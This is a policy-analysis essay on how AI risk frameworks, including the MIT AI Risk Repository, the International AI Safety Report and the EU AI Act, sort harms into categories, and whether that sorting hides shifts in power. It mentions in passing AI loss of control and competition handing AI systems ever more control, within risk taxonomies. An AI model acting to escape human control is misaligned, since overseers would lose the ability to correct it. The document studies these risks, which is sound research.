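# How separate harm categories in AI risk frameworks can hide structural change

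## How AI risk frameworks sort harms

AI risk frameworks are documents in which governments, companies and researchers set out what can go wrong with artificial intelligence and how to deal with it. They sort risks into categories, which vary between documents but often include discrimination, privacy, misinformation, malicious use, lost jobs and failures of the AI system itself. The categories make a very large subject manageable, since a privacy lawyer can work on privacy without first settling what automation will do to wages. Some critics think the categories can also hide structural change. If AI is changing who holds power, meaning who can shape what others do or what options they have, each category may capture only a small part of that change.

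A harm is an adverse effect on people, institutions or the environment, and a hazard is anything that could cause one. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers at Amazon tried to train a system to rank job applicants by their CVs. The company's hiring history favoured men, and the system learned to mark down CVs that mentioned "women", as in "women's chess club". Attempts to correct this failed, and the company dropped the project. The hazard was the skewed hiring history, which could have led to the harm of a qualified woman being turned away. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) follows the Society for Risk Analysis in defining AI risk as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" connected with developing or deploying AI.

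A taxonomy is an ordered set of categories with rules for assigning items to them. Weidinger and her co-authors, for example, divide the dangers of language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text to predict words) into six risk areas. Each heading in such a taxonomy is a harm category. A framework applies categories in assessment, regulation or company policy. In Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, for instance, AI companies describe how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated one in 2025. Researchers do not always distinguish these terms, and many published "frameworks" are simply taxonomies.

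### Where the usual headings came from

Much of the present set of headings goes back to the 2021 paper by Weidinger's team at the AI company DeepMind. The team began work in autumn 2020, before chatbots had a mass public, and drew on computer science, linguistics and the social sciences to list 21 risks in six areas:

- discrimination, exclusion and toxicity;
- information hazards, where a model leaks private or sensitive information or correctly infers it;
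- misinformation harms;
- malicious uses;
- human-computer interaction harms, which arise when people converse with a system and trust it too much;
- automation, access and environmental harms.

Weidinger and colleagues give a mechanism and a type of harm for each risk area. Misinformation, for instance, arises because a model assigns high probability to false or poor-quality statements, and the resulting harms range from bad medical advice to wider distrust of shared information. They paired the two so that knowing the origin of a harm would give a first idea of where to intervene, which remains the best argument for sorting harms. If a model leaks private data because the data were in its training set, developers can redact the set. Weidinger and colleagues also warned that a remedy for one risk can aggravate another. Measures against toxic speech, for example, can make a model work less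 well for some social groups.

The six areas are based on different criteria. Intent defines malicious uses, the conversational format defines interaction harms, and subject matter defines most of the rest. Privacy therefore appears in three areas. Leaks from training data are an information hazard, state surveillance is a malicious use, and a chatbot getting a trusting user to reveal secrets is a human-computer interaction harm. Anyone who wanted to know how much AI adds to what others can find out about people would have to combine information from all three.

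The paper does not list power as a separate entry but does mention it in the text. The discussion of discrimination, for example, notes that unrepresentative training data reflect the power of those who influence which data a model learns from. The closest entries are in the sixth area and cover inequality and job quality, and unequal access to the technology's benefits. The paper also leaves out harms from training models, such as the working conditions of data annotators, and risks that depend on capabilities several years away.

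In 2022, Weidinger and colleagues presented a shorter version, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, at a conference on fairness and accountability. The version reproduced by Slattery and colleagues lists 20 risks in six areas, ten marked as already observed and ten as anticipated. All three economic risks (inequality and job quality, damage to creative economies, unequal access) are marked as anticipated. Both papers became standard references. By November 2025, the earlier paper had 1,106 citations on Google Scholar, more than any other document in the MIT collection, and the 2022 paper had 668.

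Researchers who started from other concerns sorted harms differently. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby et al., 2023) aims to reduce harm and takes a "sociotechnical" view, meaning that it considers technology together with the people and institutions around it. When the MIT team later coded the paper against its own 24 subdomains, it found material for ten, including discrimination, surveillance, loss of human autonomy, power centralization and environmental harm. It found nothing on AI systems that pursue their own goals or fail for lack of robustness, which others consider a branch of AI safety.

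*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) added a second way of dividing the work, into three layers of evaluation. Capability evaluation tests the model and its components in isolation. Human interaction evaluation examines what happens when particular people use the system for particular ends. Systemic impact evaluation looks at the larger systems in which AI operates. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement among the people who label AI training data, lists these systems as society, institutions, the economy and the environment, and mentions effects that emerge only at scale, such as political polarization.

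The argument for layers comes from safety engineering. Older industries checked each component for possible failures and judged the whole system by the sum of those checks. Weidinger and colleagues reject that method for systems in which software and people interact very freely, because the interactions help determine whether anything goes wrong. They use misinformation as an example. A test can show that a model tends to produce false statements, but whether anyone believes them depends on who uses the system and how clearly the application labels synthetic content. Whether public trust suffers depends on social norms and on institutions such as fact-checkers.

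This acknowledgement that separate checks may not add up to a judgement of the whole comes close to the critics' worry but answers only part of it. In the worked example, the three layers extend from the laboratory to society, but all of them concern misinformation. The procedure does not require evaluators to consider the systemic findings on misinformation alongside those on jobs or privacy.

### How the MIT AI Risk Repository is built

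By 2024 there were dozens of AI risk taxonomies, and they often used the same word for different things. "Privacy" could mean that a model does not leak its training data, or that citizens are free from government surveillance. A group led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland set out to combine the existing lists in a common structure. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that the collection grew from about 770 risk categories from 43 documents in August 2024 to more than 1,700 categories in December 2025. The version that Slattery and colleagues published in March 2026 has 1,725 entries from 74 documents.

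The team's search produced 17,288 records. The reviewers used software that ranks records by likely relevance, which allowed them to stop after screening 7,945. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43, and added 31 more from 122 recommendations by experts and readers. To qualify, a document had to propose a structured classification of AI risks across several sectors. The reviewers left out work on a single risk category, work on the sources of risk at a high level of abstraction, and work that discussed the consequences of AI without naming specific risks. These rules are reasonable for a study of classifications, but they would exclude an essay that argued AI is changing society as a whole and didn't divide that change into specific risks. The Repository is therefore a better guide to how people sort AI risks than to everything people have thought about them.

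Next the team copied each risk as its source document worded it. The figure of 1,725 includes categories and subcategories, so "privacy risks" and a more specific entry about leaks of sensitive information both count. The same danger can also be counted again when it appears in another document.

The team sorted the entries using a method called best-fit framework synthesis. Researchers choose an existing taxonomy, try to code their material with it, note what does not fit, and revise the categories, repeating the process until everything relevant has a place. The method is quick, but the team acknowledges that the starting taxonomy acts as a "lens" on all that follows. They applied the method twice because some source documents classify risks by cause and others by outcome.

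The causal taxonomy began as Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 list of pathways to dangerous AI. Coders record whether a human or an AI system causes each risk, whether the outcome is intended, and whether it occurs before or after deployment, with an "Other" option for each question. The domain taxonomy began as the 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues. Its six areas, reworded, are the first six domains. The seventh, on the safety and limits of AI systems, was added because failures of that kind were among the most common entries that did not fit the original. The seven domains are divided into 24 subdomains.

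| Domain | Subdomains | Share of entries | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups | 14% | 70% |
| 2. Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; attacks on AI systems | 13% | 67% |
| 3. Misinformation | False information; pollution of the information ecosystem | 5% | 47% |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance at scale; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud and manipulation | 16% | 73% |
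| 5. Human-computer interaction | Overreliance; loss of human agency | 7% | 52% |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Power centralization; inequality and job quality; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm | 19% | 77% |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | Conflicting goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare; multi-agent risks | 26% | 78% |

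This list includes both hazards and harms. Environmental harm is an outcome, while competitive dynamics, the pressure on developers and states to race, is mainly a condition that makes other outcomes more likely, such as the release of unsafe systems. One subdomain can therefore cover a cause of an effect listed under another, and the numbering doesn't show the connection.

### One entry, one place

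Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their domains overlap. They give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which concerns both misinformation and malicious actors. Their coders still file such an entry only "in the single most relevant category". One reviewer coded each entry, and the team has not yet tested whether outsiders would code the entries the same way.

Putting each entry in only one category keeps the database tidy and the counts easy to read, but it makes a theme that is usually a secondary part of another look less common in the percentages than it is in the documents. For example, a source document might describe employers who use AI to monitor staff and so gain power over them. The coder could file this entry under privacy, job quality or power centralization, but whichever they chose, it would not count toward the other two.

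The causal taxonomy has a similar problem. Coders attributed 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to humans. The remaining 21% (20% in the supplementary table) went under "Other", which covers both risks that arise from humans and AI together and risks whose cause was unclear in the source. According to Slattery and colleagues, the source taxonomies rarely theorized interactions between humans and AI explicitly. This figure gives critics of separate categories only limited support, because they are concerned with interactions between harms, and because it also includes risks whose cause was merely ambiguous. The breakdown by subdomain is more informative. "Other" is the cause for only 9% of entries on false information and 13% of those on fraud and scams, but for 41% of those on pollution of the information ecosystem and 50% of those on loss of human agency. Authors seem to find it much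 harder to attribute a risk to either humans or AI when it involves a slow change in society.

The paper discusses interaction between harms only briefly. It lists among its limitations that it could not capture the likelihood or severity of risks, or how one risk interacts with another.

Coders gave no causal code to 245 entries. Of these, 136 gave too little information, 87 did not meet the definition of a risk, and 22 were left uncoded for other reasons. One of those reasons was breadth, and the paper's example is "damage to political and economic institutions". That phrase is hard to code because it specifies no actor, intention or timing, yet it describes the sort of outcome that interests people who study structural risk, the risk that arises because AI changes the incentives and environment in which people act. The 22 entries are little more than 1% of the database, and even if some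 of the 136 were of the same type, the coding rules did not exclude a large number of structural concerns. Where such concerns are missing, it is mostly because the source documents never contained them in a form that anyone could extract.

The Repository's maintainers have since begun to connect their data. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* presents a tool that shows risks, recorded incidents and governance documents for a chosen domain side by side. The stated reason is that some patterns are invisible when people view each dataset in isolation, which is the critics' point applied to datasets. Users still start by choosing a domain or subdomain, so the tool most directly connects different kinds of evidence within the same category.

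### Three categories with open borders

A much coarser scheme organizes the *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts prepared with the guidance of a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organizations. Its 2026 edition divides the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, by the way harm comes about. Malicious use covers criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks, which the authors define as those resulting from widespread deployment across society and the economy, cover the labour market and human autonomy. (The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in a different sense, for large-scale harm from general-purpose models.)

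Bengio and colleagues state that these categories "are not exhaustive or mutually exclusive". For example, they place manipulation under malicious use, but the manipulation section also covers companion apps whose developers meant no harm and whose users became psychologically dependent on them. Companion apps appear again under human autonomy, and the manipulation section refers readers to the sections on crime, autonomy and loss of control. The MIT coders assign each entry to one place, whereas Bengio and colleagues let a phenomenon appear twice, with a cross-reference. This makes harms harder to count cleanly, but readers can follow the connections between them, so separate headings do not force anyone to treat harms in isolation.

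The report's 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. The 2026 edition leaves these out to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, which it describes as the area with the thinnest evidence. It aims to complement broader assessments, such as that of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. The report explains this decision, which is defensible, but a policymaker who wanted to see whether job losses, weaker privacy and biased decisions all tend to favour the same organizations would now need at least two reports, so cross-references within one would not be enough. The foreword by India's minister Ashwini Vaishnaw mentions concentration of power among the wider impacts under review, but none of the eight risk sections has it as a heading.

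### The concealment claim and subdomain 6.1

The concealment claim is the criticism that sorting AI harms into separate categories keeps people from seeing a change that spans several of them. Critics usually have in mind a shift in power.

The MIT taxonomy, which covers the largest collection of AI taxonomies, already has a category for power, subdomain 6.1, "Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". It accounts for 4% of all entries, and 41% of the documents contain at least one such entry, compared with 38% for environmental harm and 37% for false information. Its description includes a few companies or governments monopolizing the most valuable systems, censorship and surveillance that gradually weaken the checks on those in charge, and the possibility of a totalitarian regime that would be very hard to dismantle.

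The entry's history weakens the reply a little. The closest equivalent in the 2022 taxonomy was unequal access to benefits because of hardware, software and skill constraints. The MIT team's next draft had "Unfair distribution of benefits", and the words "Power centralization" appeared only in the draft after that. The label now covers both who gets the benefits and who gets to decide, and a policy of cheap access for everyone could improve the first without changing the second. The source documents also differ on how centralization happens. Coders attributed 69% of the entries in 6.1 to human decisions, but classified 35% as intentional, 33% as unintentional and 31% as unclear on intent.

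The taxonomy also discusses power outside the subdomain on power centralization. Slattery and colleagues note under disinformation and surveillance (4.1) that control over public discourse can maintain or increase the power of those who have it. Under job quality (6.2) they describe workers who accept worse conditions because AI could replace them, and under competitive dynamics (6.4) they expect AI to redefine power relations in the economy and in politics. They plainly saw these connections, but how others will use the taxonomy matters more. Slattery and colleagues recommend the 24 subdomains to companies as a checklist for design reviews, and suggest that organizations show due diligence by documenting how they address each relevant one. A company could do this conscientiously, with separate notes on surveillance, job quality and power centralization, without assigning anyone to read the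 three notes together.

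## What structural change and a shift in power mean

Anyone reading the notes on surveillance, job quality and power centralization together would need to know what to look for. The obvious candidates are structural change and a shift in power, but neither phrase has a settled meaning. A lawful monopoly, a coup and a widening income gap each qualify under some definitions but not others.

### The last step in a causal chain

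Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, introduced the idea of structural risk to AI policy. At the time, analysts usually divided the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant using AI unethically, for example by faking videos to disrupt politics. Accidents meant AI systems behaving in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that both views tended to focus on the last step in the chain of causes, which was the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. The usual remedies, such as ethical guidelines for engineers and punishment for culprits, also apply to that step. But the chain is often much longer, and a technology can add to the danger near the start of it by changing people's incentives and surroundings, which social scientists call structure.

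Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the role of railways in the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, European armies depended on interlocking train timetables, so governments had to decide quickly whether to mobilize and could not easily mobilize only in part. Even a government that only wanted to defend itself therefore had a reason to mobilize early and fully if it was unsure what its neighbours intended. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, yet they may have made the war more likely and larger. Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that scholars still dispute how much the railways mattered, but the example illustrates how a technology could cause this kind of harm even if the interpretation is wrong.

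Zwetsloot and Dafoe use a structural perspective to examine how AI changes the environment in which people make decisions, and how that environment changes what people do with AI. Nuclear deterrence illustrates the first effect. It works only if each state could still strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to find submarines and missile launchers, a state might fear losing that ability and feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, even if its aims were purely defensive. The resulting fighting need not involve any AI system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe treated the plausibility of this scenario as an open question.

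The article traces harms from several familiar categories to changes in how the economy works. AI could produce monopolies if it brings increasing returns to scale, displace workers if it makes capital a better substitute for labour, and erode privacy if it makes data easier to collect and sell. This comes close to what critics of separate categories have in mind, but the three mechanisms are different, and any one could occur without the others. The article gives no reason to think that they are parts of a single change.

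Their best-known example concerns the other direction, from structure to AI. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber car hit and killed a pedestrian. Commentators at first blamed unreliable vision systems. Investigators later found that the car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Better engineering might have helped, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that reducing the danger also meant changing the pressures on the engineers, which countries usually do through regulation and liability law. This is harder between countries, because no common authority can impose such rules on rival armies that each fear being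 slower than the other.

They test whether a problem is structural by asking whether the level of risk would stay much the same if one agent behaved differently. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the test. Suppose 50 engineering teams work under the same commercial pressure, and each independently has a 2% chance per year of cutting a corner that leads to a death. The chance of at least one such death in a year is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If one team eliminates its own risk, the chance falls only to about 63%. If a new liability law halves every team's risk, it falls to just under 40%. The careful team still prevents its own accident, so a structural explanation of the overall risk is compatible with blaming a particular team for a particular death. The result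 also depends on how many separate decision-makers there are. If one company set safety policy for all 50 teams, that company could achieve as much as the law by changing its own behaviour.

### A perspective or a category

People soon began to talk about "structural risks" as a third category beside accidents and misuse. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) argued against this, treating structure as a perspective that an analyst can apply to any risk, including accidents and misuse. On that view, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, but an analyst can still ask how much bad incentives contribute to a given danger, and whether changing them would reduce it more than other measures would.

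They did find two groups of risks that the perspective brings out, corresponding to the two directions in the 2019 article. "AI risks with structural causes" include the Uber crash and scenarios in which competition pushes well-meaning firms and armies to give AI systems more and more control, an idea close to gradual disempowerment. "Non-AI risks partly caused by AI" include nuclear war after AI weakens deterrence, and monopolies that arise because AI makes large companies easier to coordinate. Both groups overlap with misuse and accidents.

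*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-authored, turned the 2019 test into a definition. Under that definition, structural risks are harms from the interaction of several people, organizations or AI systems that could not have been prevented just by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intended) or one system's safety controls. The Uber crash, the standard example, doesn't qualify, because one safety control, the emergency brake, would have prevented it. The 2019 test concerned the level of risk, whereas the 2025 definition concerns the harm itself, and that small change is enough to exclude the crash.

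Shah and colleagues say that their four areas of risk (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) overlap and are not a categorization. They still leave structural risks out of their paper's scope, because each tends to need its own approach and often new norms or institutions, which an AI developer cannot easily supply. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside checks on leading AI companies, also does not design its list of risks around structural ones, though it allows for audits that cover them. These limits are reasonable for technical papers, but they show a practical drawback of treating structure as a category, which can be left to someone else. Structure is harder to set aside when it is treated as a perspective, because it then also applies to the misuse and accidents that remain in scope.

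The choice of definition also affects what counts as evidence. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools for AI agents, describes the structural risks of such agents as mostly theoretical so far. The risks it refers to arise when large numbers of agents stand in imperfectly for human operators. If structural risk instead means any danger that bad incentives have increased, it had already caused a death in 2018.

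Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, prefers to keep a classification and sorts structural risks by what comes first:

- **Antecedent structural causes** are existing norms or pressures that lead people to use or release AI dangerously. Kilian's example is the open-source tradition among programmers, which encourages developers to publish powerful models whose safeguards others can remove.
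- **Antecedent AI system causes** begin with the technology, as when recommendation algorithms gradually change what people see and perhaps what they want.
- **Deleterious feedback loops** are cycles in which each step worsens the next. Kilian describes how Chinese efforts to merge civilian and military research increased American distrust. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips, and China then developed its own chip industry faster.

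The feedback loops are the useful addition because the other two classes can't describe a race in which each side responds to the other. Kilian admits that the scheme has a chicken-and-egg problem. How an analyst classifies a case depends on which event they treat as the start, and an account of the chip dispute could start in either country. The evidence is also uneven. Kilian presents the political effects of recommendation algorithms largely as a widely held belief, and proposes simulations and scenario exercises to study the loops further.

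Kilian names trust, power and incentives as the three forces that drive structural risk, from the individual to the global level. Power is thus both a cause of the process and one of its results. This is plausible, since powerful companies can use their position to gain more power, but it makes the concealment claim harder to test, because an analyst who counts power as both cause and result can find it anywhere. A useful test has to specify in advance whose power is expected to increase, and over whom.

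Someone who co-wrote the 2022 clarifications later told a reader that the concept of structural risk "mostly just introduces unnecessary/confusing abstraction". The cause of a harm can be bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, often all three, and nobody can say how large a part incentives must play to make a risk "mostly" structural. Another comment suggested using the law's scale of fault instead, which runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to pure accident. That scale would describe the Uber engineers better than either "accident" or "misuse" does. But it grades a person's fault, so it would not apply to the railway timetables.

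### Incentives and blame

Krueger (2023) criticized the original pair of terms in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, arguing that most existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) is structural, like climate change. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, so "misuse" wrongly suggests malicious intent. "Accident" suggests that nobody could have foreseen the outcome, which excuses developers who should have known better. Krueger expected reckless deployment by people willing to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

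Several readers replied that "accident" implies no such excuse. John Wentworth associated the word with obvious dangers that nobody had dealt with, as in industrial accidents. Steven Byrnes pointed out that the official inquiry into the Three Mile Island nuclear accident assigned plenty of blame. Byrnes also wanted to keep some way to distinguish an AI system that kills people against its makers' wishes from one that kills because its makers want it to, since newcomers tend to assume the latter. Krueger then clarified that the main objection was to using the two words as if they covered everything.

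Much of this dispute was about connotations, as Byrnes suspected, but Rohin Shah, later first author on the DeepMind paper, raised a more substantial point. He noted that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" can sound as if no particular person or organization did anything wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that talk of accidents makes people think developers need only be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful. A structural account helps critics of separate categories explain how harm can occur without a culprit. If they also want to say that particular companies or governments are gaining power, they have to identify who can change the incentives and who benefits from leaving them alone.

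### Systemic risk in law and in the literature

"Structural" and "systemic" are easy to confuse, so it helps to use "structural" for how a risk arises and "systemic" for how much of society it would damage. The Uber crash had structural causes but killed one person. A lone terrorist who used AI to make a biological weapon could threaten a whole country, but the immediate cause would be ordinary misuse. An arms race that ended in nuclear war would be both structural and systemic.

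Authors do not keep to this division. *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (2019) uses "systemic risks" for risks that result from how AI shapes, and is shaped by, its social, economic and political environment, which is almost exactly what Zwetsloot and Dafoe called structural. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) classes power concentration as a systemic risk and explains that such risks can arise without any single AI system behaving badly. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic" for risks from widespread deployment.

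The term "systemic risk" was used in finance before it was applied to AI. Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, trace it through banking regulation, where it refers to the breakdown of a whole financial system rather than the failure of one part. If a bank fails, its creditors may be unable to pay their own debts, and the losses spread. The danger lies in the connections between banks, so an inspector could find every bank sound on its own and still miss it.

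The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk rather differently. Under point 65 of its *Article 3*, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the sequence of firms that build on a model and sell the results. EU legislators amended the Act on 8 July 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide from a Slovenian regulator, but left this definition unchanged.

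The definition covers many kinds of harm, but only when the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Hacker and colleagues object that this ties the risk to properties of single models, whereas decades of work on finance drew attention to interactions. Large-scale discrimination may fall outside the definition because less advanced models can discriminate too, so the risk is not specific to the leading ones. A small system deep inside critical infrastructure could also fall outside it. Hacker and colleagues would judge a risk by the scale of the damage, whether the collective harm exceeds the sum of individual harms, whether the harm is irreversible, and whether failures can cascade. These criteria would suit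 a shift in power better, because a society may be unable to reverse one and its effects can exceed what individual victims could report.

Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, finds the legal concept too vague as well as too narrow. Systemic risk in finance has well-documented cases such as the 2008 crisis, while the systemic risks of general-purpose AI are speculative and diffuse. Carey argues that the Act uses the term as a stand-in for uncertainty about what these models will do, and leaves much of its definition to the companies that build them. If that is right, the companies whose power is in question have some say in whether a concentration of power counts as a risk.

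*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk et al., 2024) draws on 86 of 1,452 screened documents to identify 13 categories of systemic risk: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security, and warfare. The power category covers the concentration of military, economic or political power in those who possess or control AI. Recital 110 of the Act, which gives examples of systemic risk, mentions effects on democratic processes and economic security but not concentration of power.

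Uuk and colleagues put power, the economy and democracy in separate categories. They also list 50 sources of risk, including surveillance capabilities, dependence on a few AI providers, job automation and winner-take-all competition. Any of these could contribute to a shift in power as well as to other harms. They describe the categories as interconnected and say the risks may amplify one another. They also observe that systemic risks tend to accumulate gradually, which connects the taxonomy to work on accumulative risk. The taxonomy is a first version based on a rapid review, and it records what academics have discussed without judging whether any of the risks is plausible.

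### Four senses of power

Political theorists have argued for decades about what power is. Four views are common, and each calls for a different kind of evidence.

| Sense | What power is | What would count as a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositional | A capacity to bring about significant outcomes, whether or not anyone uses it | Someone gains or loses real options, such as the option of changing supplier |
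| Episodic | One party's exercise of power over another, by force, manipulation or authority | A party begins to give way in disputes that it used to win |
| Systemic | The way laws, norms and institutions favour some people over others | New rules or dependencies benefit whoever holds a certain position, even after the holder changes |
| Constitutive | The shaping of people's beliefs, wishes and habits by the power they live under | People exposed to a system come to want or believe different things from similar people who were not exposed |

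The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the classic episodic account of power in 1957, writing that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Steven Lukes at first defined power similarly, as A affecting B against B's interests. He later accepted Peter Morriss's criticism that power is a capacity that someone can have without exercising it. Lukes also came to think that someone can be powerful by serving other people's interests, so a company can be powerful even if its customers are happy.

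Morriss warned of two mistakes, both easy to make about AI. The "vehicle fallacy" is to confuse power with the resources that produce it. The number of chips or users a company has is some evidence of its power, but a company with many chips and ten strong rivals may be unable to make anyone do anything. The "exercise fallacy" is to recognize power only when someone uses it. If publishers change their websites because they expect a search company to demand it, there is no order or dispute to record, although the company clearly has power over them. A researcher can better detect a dispositional shift by asking what would happen in a conflict, such as whether customers could leave and what they would lose by leaving, or whether a strike would still stop production if AI could do the work.

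A systemic shift, in this sense, is a change in the positions that actors hold relative to one another. Kilian suggests that governments rushing to adopt AI for security reasons may come to depend on a few companies. If a government could replace one supplier only with another that had the same power over it, the dependence would result from the arrangement rather than from any one company. Laws, contracts and technical standards leave records, so researchers can observe this kind of change fairly well. Constitutive power, the sense most associated with Michel Foucault, is much harder to study. To show that a recommendation algorithm has changed what people want, researchers would need to compare its users with similar people who did not use it, but people who choose a particular feed usually differ from those who don't.

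These senses of power can be used together. Mark Haugaard, a theorist of power, treats power as a family of related concepts and would choose among them by usefulness. The working definition here is that power is a capacity to shape what others do or what options they have. This definition is essentially dispositional, and the other senses help explain where that capacity comes from and how people use it.

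A shift in power can also go either way, toward concentration or away from it. In the debate over open-source AI, Kilian cites Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who argues that restricting access to models centralizes power. Kilian replies that releasing them fully can help hostile states and malicious groups. Both could be right, because open release might weaken the leading companies while strengthening attackers. That would shift power without centralizing it, and would be evidence against the claim that AI concentrates power.

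### A monopoly, a coup and an income gap

Suppose one AI company wins nearly the whole market by offering a better product. It breaks no law, and its costs fall as it grows, so rivals cannot catch up. This is a structural change by the 2019 test, because if the company had held back, another would probably have taken its place. The company gains dispositional power as soon as its customers have nowhere else to go, even if it keeps prices low for years. Its episodic power would become visible only when it raised a price or refused a customer. The company would have much less power than its market share suggests if a regulator could cap its prices or new competitors could enter easily. The AI Act's definition would probably not cover the case if the monopoly rested on falling costs and customer habits, because neither is specific to the most advanced models. In the scheme by Uuk and colleagues,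 the case would fit under power, and perhaps under the economy too.

In a sudden coup, a small group uses AI systems to take over a government. This is a clear shift in episodic power, but it looks like plain misuse, because stopping the plotters would have prevented it. The structural question is why so few people could do it. Past plotters needed soldiers and officials who might refuse to cooperate. If AI systems could replace them, then before anyone tried a coup, ordinary people would already have lost the ability to block one. An observer who watched only for seizures of power would miss this earlier dispositional shift, which critics of separate categories would most want to detect. Not every coup centralizes power, though. When one general overthrows another, power may change hands without becoming more concentrated.

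The example also shows a limit of the one-agent test. The more power a single actor has, the more outcomes depend on what that actor does, as with the company that set policy for all 50 engineering teams. A society under one ruler could therefore have few structural risks by this test but highly concentrated power. Because structural risk and power centralization are different properties, a framework that covers one may not cover the other.

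The income gap is the hardest of the three. AI could greatly increase the income of people who own capital while everyone else earns the same as before. If strict rules on political donations hold and legislators respond to poor voters as much as they ever did, political influence is unchanged. Economic power may still have shifted, for instance if the newly rich buy up housing and leave others with fewer places to live. But if the others keep all their options and their bargaining position at work, inequality has risen without a shift in power, and calling it one would repeat the vehicle fallacy. This may not last, because the rich can buy influence in ways that donation rules don't cover, but that is a prediction about a later change and needs its own evidence.

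Uuk and colleagues can distinguish wealth inequality from concentrated power because only wealth inequality belongs to their economic category. The MIT taxonomy makes this harder. Slattery and colleagues define its subdomain 6.1 to cover resources as well as power, so a coder might file the income gap there because of the resources alone. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the same definition. The 272 experts it surveyed placed power centralization among the most severe of 24 risks for 2025 to 2030. Their ranking shows serious concern, but experts could have given the same answer whether they feared rule by a few companies or a very unequal distribution of income.

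## How separate categories can hide a joint change

Even researchers who agreed on what power is, and on whose power to measure, could miss a shift if several offices each held a small part of the evidence. According to the concealment claim, this is what happens with AI, and the sorting of harms into categories is part of the reason. The claim depends on four premises:

1. One process contributes to harms in several categories.
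2. Each category shows too little of the process to prompt action.
3. Nobody combines the findings.
4. Combining them would change what people do.

In a hypothetical city, one company sells AI software for hiring, monitoring and scheduling to most employers. An equality agency finds that the hiring tool rejects slightly more older applicants than it should. A privacy regulator finds the monitoring intrusive but legal. The labour ministry notices people changing jobs a little less often and wages rising a little more slowly. None of them thinks its finding justifies action. Someone who read all three reports might suspect that workers who fall out with one employer now face the same software, and perhaps the same record of their behaviour, at most other employers. Threatening to quit would then be less effective, and workers would have lost power even if no employer had yet taken advantage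 of it.

The suspicion is wrong if the three findings have separate causes, for example if wage growth slowed because a factory closed and the hiring tool learned its bias from old data. Zwetsloot and Dafoe traced monopoly, job losses and weaker privacy to changes in how the economy works, but they described a different mechanism for each. Critics can't support the premise by naming a very general process. Companies' growing use of AI, for instance, contributes to almost every AI harm, but it doesn't show that anyone has gained power over anyone else.

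Evidence from one category may also be enough to prompt action. If the software company's market share led a competition authority to step in, the authority would not need the other reports.

The premise that nobody combines the findings is the easiest to refute, because a journalist, a trade union or a parliamentary committee could combine them without anyone's permission. Critics also have to show that the categories are part of the reason nobody did, since agencies that lacked data or staff would have missed the change whatever categories they used.

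Finally, the combined report has to lead to different action. Its readers might recommend only what the three agencies would have done anyway, or there might be no authority with the legal power to do more. Finding the hidden change would then have no practical effect.

### Categories and silos

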